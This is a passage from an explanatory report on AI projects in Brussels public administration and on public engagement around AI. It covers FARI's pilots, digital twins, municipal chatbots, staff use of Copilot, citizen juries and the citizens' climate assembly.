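Dalla Giovanna's undated article describes this last step as ongoing, while FARI's *SimpLex* (2022) mentions only a study of whether a central database was feasible. The work produced a database and testing tools at the pilot stage, but no public launch of the SimpLex platform is known. easy.brussels would be an obvious user of the software, since its missions include a simplification test for new projects.

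SimpLex is closer to FARI's aim of serving the common good than the other two pilots in one respect, because anyone who has to obey or apply Brussels law could benefit. FARI also planned to use "legal design", which presents rules in clear and visual ways, to help residents of many nationalities and those with weak digital skills. Those residents can benefit only once an administration puts the tools online.

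The published accounts of all three pilots come mainly from FARI, its universities and the minister who commissioned the work. They explain the methods fairly well but cannot replace an outside evaluation, particularly for the pet-advertisement screening and job-matching tools, whose accuracy matters most to individuals.

### The digital twin and FARI's later urban projects

According to FARI's *Public Administration*, the institute planned to work on "digital twins" for the city after the pilots. A digital twin is a virtual copy of real things and processes that uses data from them to change as they do. An ordinary 3D map shows where a street is, but a twin could also show current traffic and let planners simulate where cars would go if the street were closed.

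Paradigm, FARI and the municipality of Ixelles held a workshop on digital twins on 17 November 2023, focusing on the Tulipe neighbourhood. Participants identified possible uses in monitoring pedestrian and bicycle traffic, modelling buildings in 3D, and simulating car traffic. They intended to develop prototypes, with FARI's researchers contributing in 2024. The workshop was meant to prepare a pilot, and there is no sign of a twin in everyday use. De Smedt's plans for a region-wide twin were still vague in April 2026.

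The traffic simulation would suit FARI's idea of solidarity particularly well, because the founders worried about the combined effect of navigation apps, and the simulation could show planners that effect. For the simulation to serve the common good as FARI defines it, residents of the affected streets would also need a say in how planners use the results.

FARI has also worked on traffic in the TORRES project. It announced the project's completion with the promise of "new AI insights", which suggests research findings, and its headline does not mention a new traffic system.

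Other projects are European and less closely tied to the Brussels administration. CitCom.ai is a network of sites where companies can test AI and robotics for cities under realistic conditions. FARI's *Participatory and Inclusive Society* lists it as a project under Digital Europe, an EU funding programme. This testing comes before the pilot stage, and a product that does well may still need a city willing to buy it.

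FARI joined AI4GOV-X in February 2025, with partners from 21 countries, to create an online master's programme on AI for the public sector. The project runs until January 2029 and aims to train 800 students through the full programme, according to FARI's *AI4GOV-X (DIGITAL Project)* (2025). Brussels' experience with chatbots has shown that an administration needs staff who can maintain a system once the developers have left, and the project could help meet that need.

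### The municipal chatbot, from "Pierre" to Berchem-Sainte-Agathe

The municipality of Woluwe-Saint-Pierre was one of the first in Brussels to try a chatbot, which it named "Pierre". It introduced Pierre as part of a "smart city" strategy that began in 2019. Residents could use the chatbot to enrol a child in a French-speaking nursery, renew a parking permit or check opening hours, but very few people used it.

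Sylvie Aerts, who is responsible for administrative simplification at the municipality, described the chatbot's problems to Paradigm. The first version followed fixed dialogues and could not learn. If a resident used a slightly different word from the expected one, Pierre could not answer. The municipality then switched to a simpler product from another supplier but had not assigned anyone to maintain the content. When opening hours changed in summer, staff sometimes forgot to update the chatbot.

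Pierre remained active until 2023. Aerts said it had brought in few nursery enrolments or permit renewals. The municipality had no reliable usage figures because tests by its own staff had distorted them. The best evidence of how much residents used Pierre is that they hardly reacted when the municipality switched it off. The municipality chose to focus on its online counter instead.

Modern language models largely solve Pierre's problem with unexpected words, but not the one with the summer opening hours. A fluent chatbot with an outdated timetable may even do more harm than a less fluent one, because residents have less reason to doubt its answer.

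Paradigm tested the newer technology in 2024, in two trials of six to eight weeks. In the first, it worked with IBM and the IT company NRB on a chatbot to guide users of IRISbox, the Region's online counter for administrative procedures. The chatbot detected the user's language, gave information for the right municipality and linked to the relevant form. It ran in a closed test environment. Paradigm attributed the quality of the answers to the chatbot's knowledge base, and concluded that administrations must review their information before extending such a tool.

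This is because these systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program looks up relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and the language model writes an answer from them. This reduces the risk that the model invents something. But if the documents are wrong, the answer will probably be wrong too, so somebody still has to keep them correct, a job that nobody had in Woluwe-Saint-Pierre.

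The other trial used AI to help staff at Parking.brussels, the regional parking agency, answer complaints. The AI summarised cases and drafted replies, using software from Salesforce and with support from the consultancy Deloitte. Paradigm called the summaries impressive, but the replies scored 86% for quality on average, against 91% for replies that staff wrote without AI. Paradigm also found that well-trained staff were just as efficient without it.

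Paradigm said this was because staff knew their existing method well and were still learning the new one, in a trial rather than with a finished product. That is plausible, and language models have improved a lot since 2024. But Paradigm did not publish how many employees or complaints the trial covered, so the five-point difference could be chance. It also measured how long staff took to analyse complaints and write replies, but did not publish the times. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI would save the agency work.

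Paradigm's *Orchestrating public innovation* (2026) announced on 10 March that the municipality of Berchem-Sainte-Agathe and its public centre for social welfare, which provides income support and other social assistance, would each have a public chatbot available day and night. Paradigm called this a first in Belgium for a welfare centre and a first in the Region for a municipality. The claim about the municipality is true only if Pierre does not count as AI. Kortrijk, in Flanders, has had an assistant based on ChatGPT since 2023.

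| | "Pierre" | Trials of 2024 | Berchem-Sainte-Agathe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Fixed dialogues, then a simpler tool | Generative AI with IBM and Salesforce software | AI, supplier not named |
| Staffing | Nobody assigned to updates | Temporary teams from Paradigm, public bodies and suppliers | Editorial committee, staff training and early support from Paradigm |
| Safeguards | Website and online counter as alternatives | Closed test environment for IRISbox | Supervision by the local authorities; counter, phone and email remain |
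| Use | Marginal | Tests only | No figures at launch |
| Status | Withdrawn service | Finished pilots | Service being introduced |

The change in staffing is probably the most important, because it addresses what Aerts saw as Pierre's main weakness. An editorial committee can correct an answer when a rule changes, as long as the municipality keeps the committee going after Paradigm's extra support ends. Paradigm has promised this support for "the first few months" and says it will also help local teams analyse how people use the chatbots.

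A 2023 Brussels law on digital administration gives people the right to an alternative to online services, with at least a physical counter, a telephone service and post. Keeping these channels open is also a sensible precaution, because people with weak or limited digital skills are among the most likely to need a welfare centre and the least likely to get help from a chatbot. According to Paradigm's annual report for 2023, they make up 31% of residents aged 16 to 74.

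The welfare centre is also where a wrong answer could do the most harm. If the chatbot wrongly suggests that someone does not qualify for support, that person may never apply. Paradigm advises public bodies to have people check critical answers, test for bias, test with a varied public, let users report problems and assess the effects on privacy before launch. In the announcement, Paradigm promised public control but did not say whether Berchem-Sainte-Agathe had taken these steps.

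Paradigm said the assistants adapt to French or Dutch and to local differences, for example in school enrolment. It also said foreign users would get clear information in their own language, but it named no languages other than French and Dutch.

The assistants could serve the common good in FARI's sense by making public information easier to reach outside office hours, especially for people who find it difficult to visit a counter or make a phone call. The number of conversations alone would not show that they do. Paradigm recommends tracking how many questions a chatbot resolves, how satisfied users are and how often it passes them to a human. For the welfare centre, it would also help to know whether more eligible people apply for support.

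Experience in Wallonia suggests that expectations should be modest. In February 2025, its tax administration introduced a telephone assistant that did not use AI, to relieve a service that received up to 1,000 calls and emails a day. By the time Paradigm published its booklet that October, the number of calls had not fallen significantly. Callers mostly used the assistant to get a link to the right web page. Paradigm still hopes to offer the Berchem-Sainte-Agathe solution to other public services, which would fit its plan for a shared platform of AI agents. Woluwe-Saint-Pierre has not given up either. In 2025 it was working on a voice assistant that would draw on the municipality's website.

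### AI for the Region's own staff

Officials also use AI themselves. The regional public service (SPRB), the Region's central administration, has 1,494 employees in eight departments, including mobility, housing and local authorities. It began testing Microsoft's Copilot in early 2025 to find out which uses were helpful. Copilot is now the generative AI tool that staff may use by default, according to the SPRB's activity report for 2025. Unlike most of FARI's work for the administration, it is in use.

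Valery Tamgnoue Guimfacq, the SPRB's AI specialist, helped draw up the rules for using AI. The SPRB posted guidelines to its internal platforms and adopted a charter covering security, ethics and environmental effects. Staff must protect personal data, and the SPRB wants to prevent "shadow IT", meaning programs that employees use without the IT department's permission. An approved tool can help, because officials who have one are less tempted to paste confidential documents into free chatbots.

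The SPRB also considers possible bias and the environmental impact of digital tools, which correspond to two of the seven requirements FARI borrowed from the EU. It has not published how many employees use Copilot, what they use it for or how much time it saves. It has also not published the tool's energy use, although it aims to halve its own CO2 emissions by 2030.

Tamgnoue Guimfacq also led a project with FARI on AI that does not generate text or images. The aim is to automate selected parts of public services transparently and improve the services residents receive. Such systems can suit administrative work better than a chatbot, for example when an office only needs to sort incoming requests into known categories and can check the results against past cases. The SPRB planned to deploy the project in 2026 but did not say which service would use it.

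## Public engagement and training on AI

FARI's founders wanted to involve the people whom AI affects from the start, but residents hardly appear in the published accounts of its first pilots. Most of the institute's contact with the public takes place in other activities, which it calls "engagement". The word can mean informing people about AI, training them to use or question it, asking for their advice, or letting them decide. These activities differ in how much participants can change. Visitors who watch a robot demonstration learn something, but the robot's makers do not have to listen to them. People asked for advice can hope for an answer, but only those with the power to decide can stop a project that its promoters want.

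### Showing people how AI works

FARI informs the public mainly through its Test and Experience Center, on the ground and first floors of BeCentral. According to FARI, guided tours take groups of up to 15 people and last 30 to 90 minutes. Demonstrations have included exoskeletons, smart prostheses, swarm robots, and neighbourhoods that share energy.

The centre is open by appointment only, so commuters passing through Central Station cannot walk in. The visitors FARI mentions came from organisations: the European Commission, the arts centre Bozar and Muntpunt, a Dutch-language library. FARI's description gives no attendance figures, but the size of the groups roughly limits attendance. One full tour on each of 200 working days would bring in 3,000 people a year, equivalent to about one in 400 Brussels residents.

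The center is also a showroom for the Region's AI sector. Companies and laboratories can use it to improve prototypes, and it houses sustAIn.brussels, the advice hub for companies. In FARI's *Brussels now hosts a state-of-the-art public-oriented AI Test & Experience Center*, co-director Hans De Canck said the center was important for making the Region "a key player" in European AI.

The fourth floor houses the CAVE (Computer Augmented Virtual Environment), which urbanNext describes as the largest in Belgium. A CAVE surrounds visitors with large images, so a planner can take a group through an unbuilt street. FARI intends it mainly for policymakers, scientists and urban planners. FARI announced four visits to the CAVE for its November 2026 conference, to see a "traffic twin" that predicts congestion and a "policy twin" that connects urban data. The digital twin work had therefore reached the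 demonstration stage, though not necessarily everyday use.

FARI's "data walks" need less equipment. Participants walk through the city centre to see where data is collected around them. FARI announced one walk in French and one in Dutch for the same conference. It has also adapted the format for public computer rooms, where it is more likely to reach people who have no computer at home and would not book a tour.

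### Training officials, students and go-betweens

FARI plans to use its recovery money for an "AI Academy" and has announced a worldwide online course with UNESCO on AI and digital transformation in government. A worldwide course can explain what a language model is, but Brussels officials would need separate training for local tasks, such as checking a chatbot's answers about parking permits. It is unknown how many officials in the Region have completed a FARI course.

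Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Postgraduate AI for the common good* describes hands-on postgraduate training in which participants apply "AI innovation toolkits" to a case of their own. An official could, for instance, bring a backlog of complaints and find out whether AI would help.

Other projects train people who in turn help residents. ALGO-LIT, which receives funding from the EU's Erasmus+ programme, is about understanding algorithms. Its audience includes digital inclusion workers, who help people with online forms and devices. FARI invited these workers to answer a survey on the subject. Training them makes sense because they may be the only people a resident can ask about an automated decision. It is unclear how many workers ALGO-LIT has trained, or whether the residents they help have noticed a difference.

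A project of "AI cafés" for non-profit organisations plans to train 30 facilitators and reach more than 500 people indirectly. FARI is to develop the method, write example cases from interviews with people in the social economy, and carry out an ethical review. LIBRA.I., another Erasmus+ project, works through libraries. Goethe-Institut's *Co-creation Workshop* reports that FARI hosted the project's partners on 4 and 6 December 2024 to design media literacy training.

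FARI and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, announced a two-day student challenge for 29 and 30 October 2026. FARI's *From Data to Policy* (2026) invited about 60 students to work on flood risks in mixed teams. Each team was to use the Commission's geographic data to find exposed people and infrastructure, produce a map or dashboard, and write a two-page policy brief. A jury would judge the results, and the first prize included an internship opportunity. The briefs were a training exercise, since no authority had asked for help with a particular decision.

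### How the Citizen Engagement Hub works

The Citizen Engagement Hub connects FARI's research groups with residents and civil society organisations. FARI's *Services for the civil society* lists digital inclusion and "AI & Democracy" as its priorities for 2025. FARI says the needs of local civil society guide the hub, but its two main forms of support start with researchers. In 2023, FARI and Paradigm launched a grant for research centres that wanted to involve citizens, and the grant supported seven projects, according to Rogliano and Pop Stefanija in *Ana Pop Stefanija*. Since 2025, the hub has also run "anchoring sessions" for FARI researchers who want to add public engagement to their work, according to Rogliano-Aubry in *Exploring in-betweenness in AI systems*.

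One of the seven grants funded a citizen jury on electricity. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe asking Brussels residents to deliberate on an AI system that would distribute power during brownouts, when there is not enough electricity for everyone. The question suits a jury because technical knowledge cannot settle who should lose power first, such as whether a bakery should be cut off before a family with a newborn baby.

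The researchers also wanted to know whether juries could offer an alternative to AI ethics written by experts. Their paper came out in June 2026, three years after the grant, which is a normal pace for research but slow for policy advice. The jury's views would change how Brussels shares out electricity only if a network operator or public authority were willing to use them.

A workshop on AI and identity illustrates the hub's method. *Between and Beyond*, the organisers' account, describes a half-day session at FARI on 26 May 2026. It was designed for civil society organisations and community workers, so the participants were not a random sample of residents. They first learned how AI systems sort people into categories and where identity gets lost in the process. For example, a system that recognises only two genders will misclassify anyone who fits neither. After individual reflection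 and a gallery walk, the participants imagined more inclusive systems in groups and then wrote a manifesto together. The manifesto can give researchers new questions, but it does not bind the companies that build such systems.

Advice can have a more direct effect when the person who asks for it is free to act on it. Anastasia Karagianni, a VUB researcher, approached the hub to test "verifemmication", her proposal to check AI systems against feminist and equality criteria before deployment. She told FARI in an interview that she wanted to know whether the idea made sense to other audiences and how they could use it. A focus group can answer those questions, and she could revise her method without anyone's permission.

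The hub's partners sometimes consult residents and officials in different ways. For a project on service robots, researchers held a workshop for public administrations in October 2024 and consulted the public at Innoviris's "I Love Science" festival, according to FARI. Visitors to a science festival are probably more enthusiastic about robots than the average resident.

### Recommendations from the annual conference

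FARI's conference is a public event that has also produced advice for the Region. In 2022 and 2023, an "observer committee" attended all the sessions and wrote recommendations. The 2022 committee had five members: one researcher each from VUB and ULB, one official from Paradigm and two from Innoviris. Its report is *What can the Brussels Capital Region do to foster responsible AI?* (Mazijn, Gossé and colleagues). The 2023 committee had two researchers and one Innoviris official, and its report is *FARI Conference 2023* (Haned, Karagianni and Verstraete, 2023).

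The officials could take the advice directly to the agencies able to act on it, but their presence may also have made the advice more cautious. In 2022, a panel of legal experts called for citizen participation in AI to be mandatory. The committee wrote only that Brussels should "lead the way" in participatory policy.

| Recommendation | Year | What followed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve knowledge of AI | 2022 | Courses from FARI and Paradigm |
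| Involve citizens in AI policy and systems | 2022, 2023 | Seven engagement grants, but no stated role for residents in choosing Paradigm's AI projects |
| Settle who is responsible when AI fails | 2022 | No regional rule known |
| Create a public register of algorithms | 2022, and in similar terms in 2023 | A workshop announced on what it should contain |
| Adopt one framework for inclusive AI | 2023 | Paradigm's policy and guide, written for its own staff |
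| Set safeguards for justice, recruitment and health | 2023 | No regional safeguards known; the EU's AI Act covers part of this |

The Region and its partners made the most progress on training and small grants, which agencies could fund without a new law or a decision by the whole government. Even this progress did not necessarily result from the recommendations, since FARI had planned its academy before the first conference.

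The clearest case of delay is the register of algorithms, a public list of the systems that authorities use, normally with their purpose and the office responsible. The 2022 committee pointed to Amsterdam and Copenhagen as models and advised Brussels not to "re-invent the wheel". Four years later, FARI's conference programme still included a workshop called "What belongs in a Brussels AI register?" A register would have let residents check whether Actiris uses the job-matching tool and which service runs the SPRB's new automation project.

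The English edition mistakenly repeats the recommendation on citizen engagement under the heading for safeguards. The actual recommendation on safeguards is in the French edition, where FARI asks for safeguards that protect fundamental rights and for regulators who enforce them. Much of this is outside regional powers, but the Region could still set rules for recruitment through its own employment service.

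### "Brussels, Capital of AI?"

FARI announced its fifth conference for 23 and 24 November 2026, with the first day at Studio Flagey, a cultural venue, and the second at BeCentral. Before the event, it advertised more than 800 participants and 50 speakers, and warned visitors about a strike on the first day.

The title, "Brussels, Capital of AI?", refers to an ambition of the new regional government. In the announcement, FARI asked whether Europe needs a capital of AI, and whether any city has found a model that gives power to local organisations and citizens. But it also described its next chapter as helping to make Brussels such a capital, and the programme for the second day left out the question mark. Because FARI depends on regional funding, it has an obvious reason to like the government's slogan, which makes it harder for the institute to question it.

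The second day's activities covered almost every level of engagement. Visitors could see robots and join a data walk, start-ups from FARI's accelerator were to present their ideas, and one session was about who decides, who benefits and who pays when AI serves the common good. The workshop on the register came closest to advice on a specific regional policy.

### The citizens' climate assembly on digital technology

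The strongest form of public advice on AI in Brussels comes from outside FARI. The Region and its environmental agency, Brussels Environment, convened the fourth citizens' climate assembly in autumn 2026. About 65 residents, chosen by lot, are considering how the Region can make its use of digital technology sustainable, fair and accessible. AI is one of several topics, alongside the environmental impact of equipment, long-term expense and dependence on technology companies. Hannaert gives 10 October as the date of the first session, with others to follow in November and December. The residents are due to deliver their recommendations in February 2027.

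Léa Rogliano-Aubry and Alice Demaret, who run the Citizen Engagement Hub, represent FARI on the assembly's Thematic Observatory, a group of experts from research, government, business and civil society. They suggest speakers and site visits, share research, comment on early proposals and help check facts. FARI says it does not want to steer the residents' conclusions. Still, the choice of speakers can influence a group that is new to a subject, and FARI has an interest in the Region's continued support for AI. The other experts on the observatory are the main protection against such influence.

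The assembly is permanent, with new members each round. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Citizens' Assemblies and the European Green Deal* (2025) describes the first round, in 2023. The organisers sent letters to 10,000 random addresses, and 297 people expressed interest. They chose 100 of these people using quotas for gender, age, place of residence, language and social background. Sixteen dropped out before the start and seven more during the process. Members met on six Saturdays and received €40 a day. A proposal needed a four-fifths majority to reach the final list.

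Young people, linguistic minorities and people with less education were under-represented in that first group. The same imbalance would matter even more in an assembly on digital technology. Hannaert reports that 40% of residents aged 16 to 74 are digitally vulnerable, and people with less education are more likely to be among them. If people with less education stay away, the assembly will discuss online counters without hearing from many of the residents who cannot use them.

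The government does not have to adopt any recommendation, but it has promised to examine all of them. It must respond within three months and again about a year later, and explain in detail why it rejects any proposal, according to *Brussels launches world's first permanent Citizens’ Assembly on Climate* by G1000, the Belgian organisation that designed the assembly. Ten members chosen by lot follow the government's work for a year and meet ministers twice. If the fourth assembly keeps to its timetable, the government's first response is due by May 2027.

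Supporters argue that residents can deal with difficult choices if they have time and good information. Ben Eersels, the director of G1000, said they may even support bold measures that authorities hesitate to take. This is an advantage for AI policy, where the Region's plans come mostly from agencies and researchers. Assembly members can also raise problems that officials can easily miss, such as the time an elderly neighbour loses when a service counter closes. They also have some power over the agenda, as 25 members of the first assembly chose the next subject, food, and later groups were to do the same.

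The main objection is that a government can answer politely and carry on as before. The first assembly gives this some support. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung found that the official responses were highly technical and tended to argue that existing policy already covered the proposals. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' Climate Assembly of Brussels, 1st Cycle Report* describes the government's report to members in May 2024, where the environment minister, Alain Maron, admitted that the follow-up was "somewhat laborious" because his administration was not used to it. A member of the monitoring group called the work sometimes frustrating and complained of jargon. Some proposals, such as changes to energy certificates for buildings, matched work the government was doing, but this does not show that the assembly changed anything.

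Part of the problem was the number of proposals. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung counted about 60 and Missions Publiques 80. With so many, a government can choose the easy ones and call the result a success. The organisers have since moved away from technical measures towards broader priorities, partly to avoid proposing what already exists. But a broad priority such as "accessible digital services" is easier to accept without doing anything. A request for a public register of algorithms by a certain date would be much harder to answer vaguely.

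Binding advice would create a different problem, because 65 people chosen by lot do not answer to voters and cannot weigh their wishes against the rest of the Region's budget. A duty to give reasons is a reasonable compromise if the reasons are specific and somebody checks them. Brussels has other experiments of this kind. In *Prove pratiche di democrazia*, King (2026) reported on a citizens' assembly about waste at the regional parliament and found both enthusiasm and disappointment around these experiments.

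The climate assembly's position is also not fully secure. Its legal framework dates from March 2024, but Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung noted in 2025 that the next government still had to define the assembly's mission and funding by decree. The third assembly began in February 2025 under the caretaker government, but the fourth will give its advice to ministers with full powers.
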